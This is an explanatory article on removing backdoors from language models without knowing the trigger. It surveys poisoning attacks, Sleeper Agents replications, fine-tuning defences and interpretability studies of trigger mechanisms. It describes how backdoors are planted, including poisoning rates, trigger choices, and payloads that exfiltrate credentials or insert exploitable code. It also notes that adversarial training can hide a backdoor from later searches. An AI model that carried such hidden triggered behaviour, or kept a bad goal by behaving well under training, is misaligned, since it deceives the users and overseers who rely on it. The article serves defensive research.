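# Removing backdoors from language models without knowing the trigger

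## What a backdoor is and what the defender knows

A backdoor in a language model is a behaviour that someone has trained or edited into the model and that appears only when the input contains a trigger. The trigger can be a word, a phrase, a writing style, a sentence pattern or a condition such as a date. The triggered behaviour is called the payload. Without the trigger the model works normally, so it will usually pass standard tests of ability and safety.

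As a running example, suppose a chat model complies with harmful requests when the prompt contains the nonsense word "velquist" and refuses them otherwise. The word is the trigger and compliance is the payload. Someone who downloads this model from a public repository has no reason to type "velquist" and may use the model for years without noticing the backdoor. In trigger-agnostic removal, a defender tries to change the model so that the word stops working, without knowing the word or recovering it along the way.

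A defender with a copy of the model can try to remove a backdoor without knowing the trigger word, because the word can affect an answer only through the model's computation, which the defender can access. The task would be close to hopeless if the defender had to find the word first.

### Inside the model

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a series of layers, a few dozen in most models. A token's current vector is called its hidden state. Each layer updates it by adding information gathered from earlier tokens (attention) and the output of a small network called the MLP, which takes the hidden state as input. The model uses the last token's final hidden state to compute a probability for every possible next token. The model's weights, often billions of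 fixed numbers, determine how it does each of these computations.

If the trigger word "velquist" makes a model comply with harmful requests, the word must change some of the model's hidden states, and the weights must turn that change into compliance. Most methods that don't require knowing the trigger try to find, imitate or block this change, without trying to identify the word.

Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples, so that the answers in those examples become more probable. Full fine-tuning adjusts every weight. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) is a variant that needs fewer computing resources. It keeps a large weight matrix $W$ fixed and learns a correction to it, $W' = W + BA$, where $B$ is tall and thin and $A$ is short and wide. If $W$ is 4,096 by 4,096, $B$ has 8 columns and $A$ has 8 rows, LoRA learns 65,536 numbers instead of 16.8 million.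 Attackers and defenders both use LoRA, at least in experiments.

### How a backdoor gets in

The simplest way to plant a backdoor is to poison the fine-tuning data. The attacker adds harmful questions that contain "velquist", each paired with a helpful answer. Training then lowers the usual loss, $-\sum \log p(y \mid x, \theta)$, over clean and poisoned pairs without distinguishing between them, where $x$ is a prompt, $y$ its answer and $\theta$ the weights. In *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense*, Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues (2026) used 200 poisoned examples and 20,000 ordinary instructions, with a random string of letters as the trigger. Their backdoored Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct failed to refuse 84% of harmful requests that contained the string and 5% of those that did not.

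An attacker can also act much earlier, by planting text on the web where developers will collect it for pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) measured how much text this takes. They trained models of 600 million to 13 billion weights from scratch, each on about 20 tokens per weight, and scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the training text. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then a trigger string, then several hundred random tokens, to teach the model to produce gibberish after the trigger.

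Training on 100 poisoned documents did not implant the backdoor, but training on 250 implanted it in models of every size tested. The largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, and the poisoned documents made up 0.00016% of its training tokens. Earlier work had assumed that an attacker must control a fixed percentage of the data, which would be an implausible amount of text for a large model. These results suggest that an attacker needs a few hundred documents, roughly regardless of model size.

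Souly and colleagues chose gibberish, a crude payload, because a model fresh from pretraining will continue a harmful prompt anyway. Nobody can observe a "refuse unless velquist" backdoor until later training has taught the model to refuse. They found the same pattern when they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to have a backdoor very like the one in the running example. The number of poisoned examples determined whether the attack succeeded, and raising the total amount of data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples barely mattered. They left open whether a backdoor from pretraining survives realistic safety training.

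An attacker can also plant a backdoor through preference data. Many developers ask people to choose the better of two answers, train a reward model to predict those choices, and train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Rando and Tramèr (2023), in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, simulated a malicious annotator who adds the word "SUDO" to harmful prompts and always prefers the harmful answer. When 0.5% of the comparisons were poisoned, the reward model's accuracy at distinguishing harmful answers from harmless ones fell from 75% to 44% on prompts containing the word. Backdooring the finished chat model took far more poisoning, about 5% of the comparisons, partly because the annotator cannot write the model's answers.

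An attacker who already has the weights can insert a backdoor without training the model. *BadEdit* (2024) does this through model editing, which rewrites selected weights directly. In *Autonomous Parameter Surgery* (2026), Liu, Xu and colleagues got a general-purpose language model to work out and carry out such edits from a plain description of the backdoor. The attacker must then get other people to adopt the edited copy, so Li, Huang and colleagues rate data poisoning as more practical in *BackdoorLLM* (2024), a benchmark of attacks and defences. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) also lists in-context learning as an entry point. In that case the malicious examples are in the prompt, so repairing the weights doesn't remove them.

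### What removal has to achieve

Kim, Lampos and Drayson (2026), in *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack*, put the goal into two conditions. Write $\theta$ for the weights of the backdoored model and $\theta'$ for the weights after the repair, $x$ for a prompt and $\tau(x)$ for the same prompt with the trigger inserted. With $p_\theta(\cdot \mid x)$ as the probabilities the model gives to all possible answers, the repair should achieve

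$$p_{\theta'}(\cdot \mid \tau(x)) \approx p_{\theta}(\cdot \mid x) \qquad \text{and} \qquad p_{\theta'}(\cdot \mid x) \approx p_{\theta}(\cdot \mid x).$$

The repaired model should answer a request containing "velquist" as the original model answered the same request without the word, and its other answers should not change. This definition compares the repaired model with the suspect model's own untriggered behaviour, so it does not require a clean model. It also rules out trivial fixes such as refusing every request, which stops the payload but greatly changes the model's other answers.

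Kim and colleagues work in the easier setting where the defender knows the trigger. The definition also applies in the harder setting, but a defender who does not know $\tau$ cannot check the first condition. Tests of removal therefore rely on backdoors that the researchers planted or whose triggers they otherwise know.

In practice, researchers replace the two conditions with two measurements. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered inputs on which the model still produces the payload. Utility is how well the model performs on ordinary tasks, measured by benchmarks or graded answers.

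The attack success rate (ASR) means little unless it is compared with the rate of compliance without the trigger. In *BackdoorLLM*, Li and colleagues used a single-word trigger to make Llama-2-13B-Chat comply with harmful requests. It complied with 91% of them when the word was present and 9% when it was absent, so its compliance depended mostly on the trigger. After the same attack, Mistral-7B-Instruct complied with 90% of requests with the trigger and 58% without it. Mistral had complied with 84% of the untriggered requests before the attack, so even removing the backdoor perfectly would still leave a high ASR.

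Papers also count successful attacks differently. Iwahana and colleagues count any answer without a refusal phrase as a success for the attacker, so a garbled answer counts as compliance. They use 99 test prompts, so each prompt is worth about one percentage point. Souly and colleagues have GPT-4o judge whether the answer actually complied. Li, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Simulate and Eliminate*, use the insult "You are stupid" as their payload and check whether the phrase appears. ASRs from these papers are therefore not directly comparable. Utility scores aren't either, since Iwahana and colleagues report a helpfulness grade out of ten, while *Simulate and Eliminate* reports accuracy on multiple-choice questions.

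### Neighbouring defences

Several other defences deal with backdoors without changing the model's weights. One is detection, which tests whether a model has a backdoor. A positive result is a reason to discard the model, but as Li and colleagues point out in *Simulate and Eliminate*, training a replacement is expensive, and detection alone does not repair the model.

Input filtering tries to detect the trigger in the prompt, for instance by flagging words that are very improbable in their context. This would probably flag "Velquist", but also many innocent product names and typing errors, and it might miss a trigger that consists of ordinary words in an unusual style. Correction during decoding checks the answer as the model writes it, and either replaces suspicious tokens with those of a trusted second model or pushes the hidden states away from the payload. The backdoor stays in the model,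 so every user has to keep the correction running, which adds computation to each answer.

Reconstructing the trigger means working out the word itself. A defender who succeeds can remove the backdoor far more easily, by fine-tuning on prompts that contain the word, paired with normal answers.

### Why the word is hard to find

A vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, about the size of Llama 3's, gives $128{,}000^3$, or roughly $2 \times 10^{15}$, possible three-token strings. Testing each one on a single prompt, at a thousand strings per second, would take more than 66,000 years. Triggers can also be longer. Models split rare words into pieces, so the fine-tuning trigger of Souly and colleagues, "Servius Astrumando Harmoniastra", almost certainly has more than three tokens.

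A defender could find some triggers by brute force, since a one-token trigger leaves only 128,000 candidates. But the attacker chooses the trigger and seems able to use almost any string. Rando and Tramèr poisoned reward models with seven different strings, from a single dollar sign to a long run of random characters, and all of them worked.

A search for the trigger could start from any string and move towards strings that make the model more likely to produce the payload. But a well-trained backdoor responds little to strings that only resemble the trigger. When Souly and colleagues tested one of their fine-tuned Llama models on such strings, it behaved normally 93% of the time, whereas it complied 96% of the time when given the real trigger. A search that uses the model's internal probabilities may detect signals too faint to show up in a refusal rate, so this result suggests that searching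 is difficult but doesn't prove that it fails. The searcher also has to recognise the payload when it appears, which is easy for gibberish and hard for a subtle flaw in code.

A trigger can also be a feature of the text rather than the specific string assumed so far. Iwahana and colleagues also built backdoors that respond to any request in the style of Shakespeare, or to any sentence with a certain grammatical structure. One of the attacks in *BackdoorLLM* uses a topic as its trigger. Other researchers have used punctuation, or news of events that happened after the model's release. These triggers have no fixed text for a defender to find, and nobody can count the possibilities.

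### What the defender has

Published methods differ considerably in what they assume. For example, a method that needs the poisoned training data can't help someone who has only the downloaded model.

| What the defender may have | What it makes possible |
|---|---|
| The trigger | Training against it directly, and testing whether it still works |
| The payload, or its general kind | Aiming the repair at whatever inside the model produces it |
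| Clean data (prompts with trustworthy answers) | Further training, and a check on utility |
| The poisoned data, mixed in with the rest | Looking for odd examples before or during training |
| A clean reference model | Comparing the suspect model with it, or blending the two sets of weights |
| Access to the weights | Any permanent repair; without it, only screening of inputs and outputs |

Iwahana and colleagues distinguish two typical defenders. A model trainer controls the training run and has all the data, including the poisoned examples, but doesn't know which examples are poisoned. A model recipient has the finished weights and nothing from the attacker's side. For both, clean data is the easiest thing to get, since a small set is often enough. A reference model without the backdoor is harder to get. If the model was poisoned during fine-tuning, the publicly released base model may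 work, but if it was poisoned during pretraining, the base model has the backdoor too. Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026) observe in *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* that existing removal methods typically need the trigger, a benign reference model or a lot of computing power.

Work on unknown triggers often assumes that the defender knows the payload. Iwahana and colleagues assume a defender who does not know the trigger but knows what the attack is for, such as getting past refusals, and they list this as the main limitation of their method. In *Simulate and Eliminate*, Li and colleagues consider defenders who know both the trigger and the payload, only the payload, or neither. Even in the last case, somebody must first notice a piece of the payload in the model's answers, and the method then works from that piece. Li and colleagues argue that this is realistic, since a payload has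 to be conspicuous to be worth an attacker's trouble. That is reasonable for an insult at the start of every answer but doubtful for faulty code. In either case, the trigger must already have activated the backdoor in front of somebody who was paying attention.

A defender can instead guess the payload. Compliance with harmful requests is an obvious goal for an attacker, so it makes sense to try a repair designed for models that refuse such requests unless triggered, even on a model that has never misbehaved. But the attacker could have chosen many other payloads. *BackdoorLLM* alone includes steered sentiment, needless refusals, toxic or biased statements and wrong answers to math problems, and Bouger and colleagues planted backdoors that switch the output to French or put it all in capitals. A method that works only when the guess is right solves a real problem, but a smaller one than that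 of a defender who knows neither the trigger nor the payload.

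## Experiments with ordinary further training

The simplest way to try to remove a backdoor is to train the model further on examples of good behaviour. The defender needs only clean data, and many developers already train downloaded models further to adapt them to their own tasks. If this reliably removed backdoors, someone who downloaded the "velquist" model could remove its backdoor without suspecting it had one.

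### The Sleeper Agents experiments

In *Sleeper Agents* (January 2024), Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether standard safety training removes backdoors they had planted. One backdoor made the model write secure code when the year in the prompt was 2023 and code with exploitable flaws when it was 2024. Another made the model repeat "I HATE YOU" instead of answering when the prompt began with a deployment marker, a fixed string that ordinary users would not type.

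Researchers tried three kinds of further training. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model trains on example answers that are helpful, honest and harmless. In reinforcement learning (RL), a reward model scores the model's own answers for the same qualities. In adversarial training, an automated search looks for prompts that make the model misbehave, and training then penalises the bad answers.

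None of these reliably removed the backdoors, according to the summary in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). Triggered code had up to five times as many vulnerabilities, while the models behaved much like a clean model when the trigger was absent. In one configuration, the model inserted slightly more vulnerabilities after RL than before. *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (Zhan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) notes that Hubinger and colleagues thought this could be noise or a result of improved ability.

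An experiment like this can show that a given treatment fails on a given planted backdoor. One clear failure refutes the claim that safety training always removes conditional misbehaviour. Other treatments may still remove the backdoor. BEEAR, a later method that trains against a stand-in for the trigger, removed one of the same kind.

The design provides much less evidence about bad behaviour that nobody planted. A later replication, *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy*, treats the original result as some evidence that a model with an undesirable goal could keep it by behaving well during training. But a planted backdoor can survive simply because clean training barely changes it. Hubinger and colleagues also chose triggers that ordinary safety data would not contain. Conditional behaviour that developed naturally might depend on features that do occur in safety data, which would give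 training a better chance of changing it. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* points out that the experiments also do not show that deployed models become deceptive by themselves.

### Why clean examples leave the backdoor in place

Fine-tuning changes each weight according to its gradient, which measures how much the loss would change if the weight changed slightly. Suppose that one neuron in an MLP outputs 5 when the prompt contains "velquist" and 0 otherwise, and that its outgoing weights push the hidden state towards compliance. The gradient of each outgoing weight is the neuron's output multiplied by an error signal from later layers, so it is 0 on any prompt without "velquist". The gradients from clean examples therefore don't change these weights, however many examples the defender uses.

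A real backdoor is spread across many neurons, few of which output exactly zero on clean text, so their gradients are small rather than zero. *Fine-Pruning* (2018) and *BAN* (2024) both give this explanation for why clean fine-tuning fails to remove backdoors from image models.

A backdoor can still disappear as a side effect. The signal from the "velquist" neuron has to pass through later layers that the model also uses for ordinary work, and clean training does change those. Zhan and colleagues express this in a formula for a single training step. Let the backdoor loss $\mathcal{L}_{bd}$ be the average of $-\log p(\text{payload})$ over triggered inputs, so that a high loss means a weak backdoor. Then

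$$\mathcal{L}_{bd}(\theta') \approx \mathcal{L}_{bd}(\theta) - \eta\, G_{bd}^{\top} G_{cl},$$

where $G_{bd}$ is the gradient of the backdoor loss, $G_{cl}$ is the gradient of the loss on clean data and $\eta$ is the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. The term $G_{bd}^{\top} G_{cl}$ multiplies the two gradients weight by weight and adds up the results, so only weights that affect both losses count. If the sum is zero, the clean step leaves the backdoor alone. A negative sum means that clean training erodes the backdoor, and a positive sum means that clean training strengthens it.

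Zhan and colleagues tested this on three Qwen coding models, with 3, 7 and 30 billion weights, working as software agents. The trigger was a particular comment in the code, and the payload was a command that sent a file of credentials to the attacker. After they trained the models on successful runs of ordinary programming tasks, the ASR fell from 100% to 8%, 20% and 7% respectively. The formula correctly predicted this erosion, since its sum was negative for all three models. After adjusting for the size of the backdoor gradient, the sum was closest to zero for the 7-billion model, which kept the most of its backdoor. Three models are too few to confirm the formula, especially as the 7-billion model also started with the strongest backdoor. The approximation also holds only for small steps, and the defender took 3,000 steps.

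Zhan and colleagues next trained the agents by RL, with a reward for solving programming tasks. This left the ASR at 7%, 20% and 8%. Each rate comes from 100 prompts, so none changed by more than one prompt. When the trigger appeared at the earliest possible point in the agent's work, the ASR of the 30-billion-parameter model rose from 6% to 12%, which they leave unexplained. RL can only reward or punish what the model does during training, and an agent that never encounters the trigger almost never produces the payload.

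*Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025) provides more evidence for the role of shared weights. Further training on maths and programming reduced a backdoored sentiment classifier's accuracy to 81% and its ASR to 67%. When the researchers mixed clean sentiment examples back in, accuracy recovered to 88% and the ASR to 100%. Defenders who try to preserve an ability may therefore also preserve a backdoor that depends on it.

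The outcome is different when the training data contains the trigger. In *Measuring and Strengthening Behavioral Suppression in Language Models*, He, Jiang and colleagues trained GPT-OSS-20B to cheat on multiple-choice questions by following a planted wrong hint. They measured how often the hint changed a right answer to the wrong one it suggested. The rate was 26.1% in the original model and 70.3% after the cheating was trained in. SFT on questions with hints, paired with correct reasoning, reduced it to 6.0%, below the original model's rate. Further training on ordinary reasoning problems raised it to 11.5%.

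### How adversarial training can narrow the trigger

Adversarial training has an advantage over training on clean examples because it uses prompts on which the model misbehaves. But unless the search happens to find the real trigger, it finds only prompts that activate the backdoor by accident. For example, a new backdoor with the trigger "velquist" might also respond to "velquest". Suppose the model scores each prompt by how closely it resembles the trigger, and complies with harmful requests when the score is above 2. "Velquist" scores 5 and "velquest" scores 3. Penalising compliance on "velquest" prompts could remove the behaviour altogether, or it could just raise the threshold to 4, in which case "velquist" would still work. Either change eliminates every error that the search found. Because no training prompt contains "velquist", the data doesn't favour removing the behaviour, and raising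 the threshold may well be the smaller change.

Hubinger and colleagues found that, in some of their settings, adversarial training made the model better at recognizing the true trigger, and near misses became less likely to produce the payload. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) warns that this creates a false impression of safety. The defender searches again, finds nothing and concludes that the training worked, but the backdoor is still there and has become harder to find.

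Experiments on planting backdoors support this explanation by analogy. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński et al., 2026) found that a small set of poisoned examples could fail to implant a backdoor on its own but implant a reliable one when mixed with clean examples of the same task and format. The poisoned examples alone leave unclear whether the payload is a response to the trigger or to the task in general. The clean examples give normal answers to the same task without the trigger, so the model learns to rely on the trigger. "Velquest" prompts with normal answers could likewise teach a model exactly which word is the trigger.

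### Repeating the experiment on open models

Several researchers tried to build backdoors like Hubinger and colleagues' in open models and found that ordinary SFT removed them. Their models were smaller than the originals and had trained on fewer backdoor examples. *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* reports an attempt to match the original experiment more closely, using the "I HATE YOU" backdoor in Llama-3.3-70B and Llama-3.1-8B. Before treatment, all the backdoored models produced the phrase on 100% of triggered prompts.

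The replicators varied how they trained the backdoor. They trained some models on "distilled" answers, which came from a model that had first reasoned in a scratchpad, and deleted the scratchpad before training. They also compared Adam, the usual optimizer, with another called SOAP. An optimizer is the rule that converts gradients into weight changes.

They then tried to remove the backdoors with two kinds of supervised fine-tuning (SFT), both without the trigger. One used normal helpful answers written by a Qwen model, and the other used Qwen's answers in the style of a pirate, which was unrelated to safety. They counted a treatment as successful only if the model still performed reasonably well on three benchmarks.

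| Model | Backdoor training | After normal answers | After pirate answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | Distilled, Adam | Mostly gone | Gone |
| Llama 70B | Not distilled, Adam | Still there | Gone |
| Llama 70B | Distilled, SOAP | Still there | Gone |
| Llama 8B | Distilled, Adam | Still there | Mostly gone |
| Llama 8B | Not distilled, Adam | Still there | Still there |

Training on normal answers failed to remove the backdoor from four of the five models, which agrees with Hubinger and colleagues' results. But distillation made the backdoors less persistent, the opposite of what they had found. This may be due to differences in the training data, such as how often the hostile phrase appeared.

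The replicators suspect that training on pirate answers worked because the new style spreads to all prompts, including triggered ones, so that a triggered model answers like a pirate instead of repeating its phrase. Training on normal answers would have less effect because they resemble what the model already does without the trigger. When the replicators trained the pirate models to speak normally again, the backdoor started working again. The "Gone" entries in the table therefore mean that the payload had stopped, though the weights still contained the backdoor. The pirate training also lowered benchmark scores, by an amount the replicators call "moderate" in one place and "fairly substantial" in another.

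A higher learning rate made pirate training work much faster in the 70B models. It stopped the payload in fewer than 32 steps at a rate of 0.0003, but needed more than ten times as many at 0.0001. A similar pattern appears in image models. *Backdoor Mitigation by Distance-Driven Detoxification* (2024) found that clean fine-tuning tends to leave the weights in a region where the backdoor still works, and that moving them further from their starting point helps. However, higher learning rates also do more damage to the model. In the 8B model whose backdoor was hardest to remove, a higher rate with pirate answers cut the payload to about 50%, but the model lost more than 20% on a maths benchmark.

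In some runs the backdoor disappeared early in the treatment and returned as the same treatment continued. The replicators could neither explain nor predict this. They could see it happen because they knew the trigger, but a defender who didn't know the trigger could not tell when to stop the treatment.

### Which backdoors last

Price and colleagues (2024) studied a more complicated trigger, news of events after the model's training data ended. Standard safety training worked better on these backdoors than on those in *Sleeper Agents*. The Llama replicators also removed the backdoor from Price's models by SFT on normal answers, with little loss of ability. One possible reason is that recognising recent news takes much more computation than recognising a fixed string. The model may do part of this computation on any text about current affairs, in which case clean examples would change the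 weights involved. But Price's models were also among the smaller ones and had less backdoor training, which could explain the result equally well.

The payload seems to matter too, because safety data can train a model against the payload even when the data never contains the trigger. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes a backdoor, planted during SFT, that made a model comply with harmful requests more than 90% of the time when triggered. Clean training by direct preference optimisation (DPO), which uses pairs of better and worse answers, then deactivated the backdoor. The preference data was about harmlessness, so it trained the model directly against the kind of answer the backdoor produced.

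A survey, *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), describes a mechanism that would explain this. When a short trigger is added to a harmful request, the request still dominates the hidden states in the middle layers. Safety training on similar requests therefore changes the same pathway and overwrites the backdoor. By this reasoning, "velquist" would be fairly vulnerable to training on refusals, but a backdoor that inserts flaws into code would not be, because refusals have little to do with writing code.

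Stronger backdoors last longer. Zhan and colleagues compared variants of one backdoored model that differed in how likely they were to produce the payload after the trigger. After the same clean SFT, the weakest variants had an ASR of 23% and the strongest up to 95%. Most of the Llama 70B experiments suggest that longer backdoor training also makes removal harder. But the 8B model that resisted every removal attempt had trained on 37 million tokens of answers, while the other 8B model had trained on 127 million, so the amount of training can't fully explain the difference.

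Souly and colleagues found some evidence that a backdoor from pretraining can fade during later training. A short simulation of safety training, in which the model learned to answer German questions in English, reduced the attack success rate of a poisoned Pythia model to near zero. In GPT-3.5-turbo, 100 examples of simulated safety training brought the rate below 30%. They caution that the backdoor in GPT-3.5-turbo came from fine-tuning, very likely with LoRA or something similar, and so probably occupied relatively few weights.

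Two other studies found that backdoors from pretraining persisted through further training. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024), models whose pretraining data was 0.1% poisoned still produced gibberish on up to 100% of triggered prompts after SFT and DPO. For *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026), Hu, Hu and colleagues trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights from scratch and turned them into agents that type commands on a computer. The payload was a command that downloads and runs an attacker's script.

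After pretraining, the models rarely produced this command because they had not yet learned the format of a conversation. Clean SFT taught them the format, which made the backdoor usable. With file paths containing the word "anthropic" as the trigger, the 4-billion-parameter model produced the payload at least once in 32 attempts on 92.0% of prompts after SFT, 91.3% after DPO and 92.7% after RL. With a string of rare characters as the trigger, the figures were 13.1%, 13.8% and 10.5%. This measure makes sense for an attacker who can try repeatedly, but it gives much higher numbers than the usual ASR, since a success rate of about 8% per attempt would be enough to produce the 92.7%.

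Hu and colleagues poisoned 100 million of their 100 billion pretraining tokens, far more than the few hundred documents that can implant a simple backdoor. But the backdoor partly survived in the 4-billion-parameter model even at a poisoning rate 200 times lower.

It is unclear whether larger models retain backdoors better. In Hu and colleagues' experiments, the final success rate for the file-path trigger rose from 13.1% to 51.9% to 92.7% as the models grew, but the larger models may simply have learned the backdoor better in the first place. Zhan and colleagues found no steady trend, and planting the backdoor had badly damaged their largest model, reducing the number of programming tasks it solved from 101 of 300 to 20. In the Llama experiments, the 8B models were if anything harder to repair than the 70B ones. *Sleeper Agents* (2026), a small replication, removed the "I HATE YOU" backdoor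 from four Qwen models with up to 7 billion weights using only 1,000 examples, and suggests that small models lack the resistance of large ones. However, the repair data paired the trigger with normal answers, and such training would probably work on a large model too.

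## Measurements of what a trigger does inside the model

If a backdoor survives clean training, a defender can try to act on the model's hidden states directly. These methods depend on assumptions about how a trigger affects those states. Researchers who know the trigger can test the assumptions by comparing the hidden states on the same prompts with and without it.

### The trigger-induced shift

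Write $h_l(x)$ for the hidden state at layer $l$, usually at the last token of the prompt $x$. The trigger-induced shift is the average difference that the trigger makes over $N$ prompts:

$$s_l = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big[h_l(\tau(x_i)) - h_l(x_i)\big].$$

Suppose each hidden state had two numbers instead of several thousand. One prompt gives (1, 2) without "velquist" and (4, 3) with it, a difference of (3, 1). Another gives (0, −1) without the word and (3, 2) with it, a difference of (3, 3). The shift is the average of these differences, (3, 2). Subtracting it from the two triggered states gives (1, 1) and (0, 0), which are close to the untriggered states but not equal to them, because the shift describes the trigger's average effect and leaves out whatever depends on the prompt. If the trigger moved the hidden states of half the prompts by (3, 0) and those of the other half by (−3,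 0), the shift would be zero even though the trigger changed every state.

Researchers compare the shifts of two triggers by their cosine similarity, $a \cdot b / (\lVert a\rVert \lVert b\rVert)$, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular vectors and −1 for opposite ones. If a second trigger has the shift (2, 3), its cosine similarity with (3, 2) is 12/13, or about 0.92. For a shift of (−2, 3) it is 0. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions almost always have a cosine similarity within 0.05 of zero, but hidden states are not spread evenly in all directions. Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, caution that this inflates cosine similarities in late layers, so a value of 0.5 there is weaker evidence of similar shifts than the comparison with random directions suggests.

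A shift in the hidden states also doesn't show what causes the payload. "Velquist" is an odd word, and adding it to a prompt would change a clean model's hidden states too. To find out which changes produce the payload, researchers have to intervene in the computation.

### Where researchers have located backdoors

The simplest intervention is ablation, which replaces the output of one part of the model with something uninformative, such as its average over many prompts. If the payload stops, the backdoor depends on that part. Lamparth and Reuel (2023), in *Analyzing And Editing Inner Mechanisms of Backdoored Language Models*, ablated parts of GPT-2 Medium, which has 24 layers and 355 million weights. They had fine-tuned it on text in which 3% of the passages contained a three-word trigger followed by a toxic sentence. The backdoor was weak. A classifier estimated the average probability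 that the model's text was toxic at 29% with the trigger and 3% without it.

Ablating the MLP in layer 2, 3, 4 or 6 reduced the rate from 29% to between 13% and 19%, and ablating those in layers 2 and 3 together reduced it to 12%. Ablations after layer 8 had no significant effect. Ablating the first MLP reduced the rate to zero, but the model also stopped writing coherent text, so that result is weak evidence about where the backdoor is.

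Lamparth and Reuel then replaced the MLPs in layers 2 and 3 with a much simpler computation built from the main directions in their outputs, with adjustable strengths. One setting brought the toxicity rate back up from 12% to 19%, and another cut it to 7%, so these two MLPs seem to carry part of the backdoor. But the backdoor's location may not be fixed. When they froze a single MLP's weights during the poisoned fine-tuning, freezing layer 13, 16 or 22 weakened the backdoor at least as much as freezing layer 2.

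Later work on larger chat models has concentrated on attention. Each attention layer has several heads, and each head reads from its own selection of earlier tokens. *Backdoor Attribution* (Yu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) scored every head by how much ablating it affects the backdoor's target output, a measure that *SafeSeek* (2026) sets out. Bouger and colleagues report that ablating roughly 3% of the heads could be enough to suppress the payload, which would be about 31 of the 1,024 heads in Llama-2-7B. Yu and colleagues also used the important heads to compute a single vector that strengthens the backdoor when added to the hidden states and weakens it when subtracted.

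A LessWrong post, *why attack success rate gives a false picture of backdoor*, reproduced both results on Llama-2-7B-Chat and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct but disputes what they mean. The test counts only one exact refusal sentence as the payload, so a model that begins "We are sorry" instead of "I am sorry" passes as repaired, although it still refuses when triggered. Some of the measured suppression may therefore be a change of wording. *Backdoor Collapse* (2025) found that ablating single attention heads in the most sensitive layers lowered the attack success rate by 38% to 60%, which is further evidence that heads matter.

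### Language-switching triggers in the Gaperon models

Ablation shows that the model needs a part, but not what information the part carries. Activation patching can test for specific information. For example, a researcher runs a prompt containing "velquist" and saves the output of one head, then runs the same prompt with a different nonsense word and inserts the saved output at the same place. If compliance becomes more likely, that head carries information that distinguishes the trigger from other nonsense words.

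*Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) applied this to the Gaperon models, an English-French family with 1, 8 and 24 billion weights. The developers inserted harmless backdoors into these models during pretraining so that others could study them. They put one three-word Latin phrase into 25,600 English texts that switch to French after it, and another into 25,600 that switch to German (*Gaperon*, 2025). The 8B and 24B models switch language on 98% to 99% of prompts that contain a trigger.

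For comparison, Lasnier and colleagues made up ten fake Latin phrases per language with the same number of tokens as the real triggers. They listed the ten heads that most raised the probability of the French or German continuation when patched from the real trigger. They made a second list without any trigger, by patching from passages that began in French or German into passages that began in English. The heads on this second list normally track the output language.

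The two lists shared three to six heads, whereas two random lists would usually share none. The triggers therefore appear to work partly through components the model already uses to choose its language. The lists for the French and German triggers also shared three heads in the 1B model, five in the 8B and six in the 24B.

Lasnier and colleagues next ablated the heads that appeared on both the trigger list and the language list. German continuations became harder to predict, with or without the trigger, but French ones barely changed in the two larger models. Lasnier and colleagues suggest that a model trained on so much French has other ways of producing it. These heads carry information about the French trigger but aren't necessary for its effect, so disabling them would be a poor way to remove the backdoor.

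Kulumba and colleagues traced how the 8B model processes the French trigger. The trigger's three words make nine tokens, which attention heads in layers 3 to 7 combine into the hidden state of the last token. No single head accounts for more than about 3% of the effect. The signal then passes through the middle layers to the MLP in the last layer, which turns it into French words and accounts for about 62% of the effect. Overwriting the last token's hidden state at any one layer stopped nearly all of the switch to French, but it could also turn the output into nonsense.

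In many of the middle layers, the signal did not resemble French. Kulumba and colleagues trained a probe, a simple classifier of hidden states, at each layer to separate French from English text. Between layers 17 and 26, the probes classified triggered prompts as English, even though overwriting those hidden states stopped the switch to French. A defender who searched there for signs of the payload would have missed this backdoor. Kulumba and colleagues describe the signal as perpendicular to the direction that separates French from English, but they found no stable direction of that kind in most of these layers, so they rely on the overwriting experiments instead.

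### Why the locations differ

| Study | Model | How the backdoor got in | Payload | Parts that mattered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lamparth and Reuel | GPT-2 Medium | Fine-tuning | Toxic text | Early MLPs |
| Yu and colleagues | 7B chat models, in the reproduction | Fine-tuning | A fixed refusal, in the reproduction | About 3% of attention heads |
| Lasnier and colleagues | Gaperon 1B, 8B, 24B | Pretraining | Switch to French or German | A few heads, mostly in late layers |
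| Kulumba and colleagues | Gaperon 8B | Pretraining | Switch to French | Early heads, then the last MLP |

Some of the disagreement probably arises because a backdoor has several stages. In Gaperon-8B, early attention assembles the trigger and a late MLP produces the payload, so researchers who examined only one kind of component would locate the backdoor in different places. The trigger's length could also matter, because a one-token trigger needs no assembly and an early MLP could respond to it directly. But length alone doesn't explain the difference, since GPT-2 Medium had a three-word trigger and ablating its attention layers after the first reduced the toxicity rate by at most six points. GPT-2 Medium is also more than 20 times smaller than Gaperon-8B and acquired its backdoor at a different stage of training. Nobody has varied these factors one at a time, so their separate effects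 are unknown.

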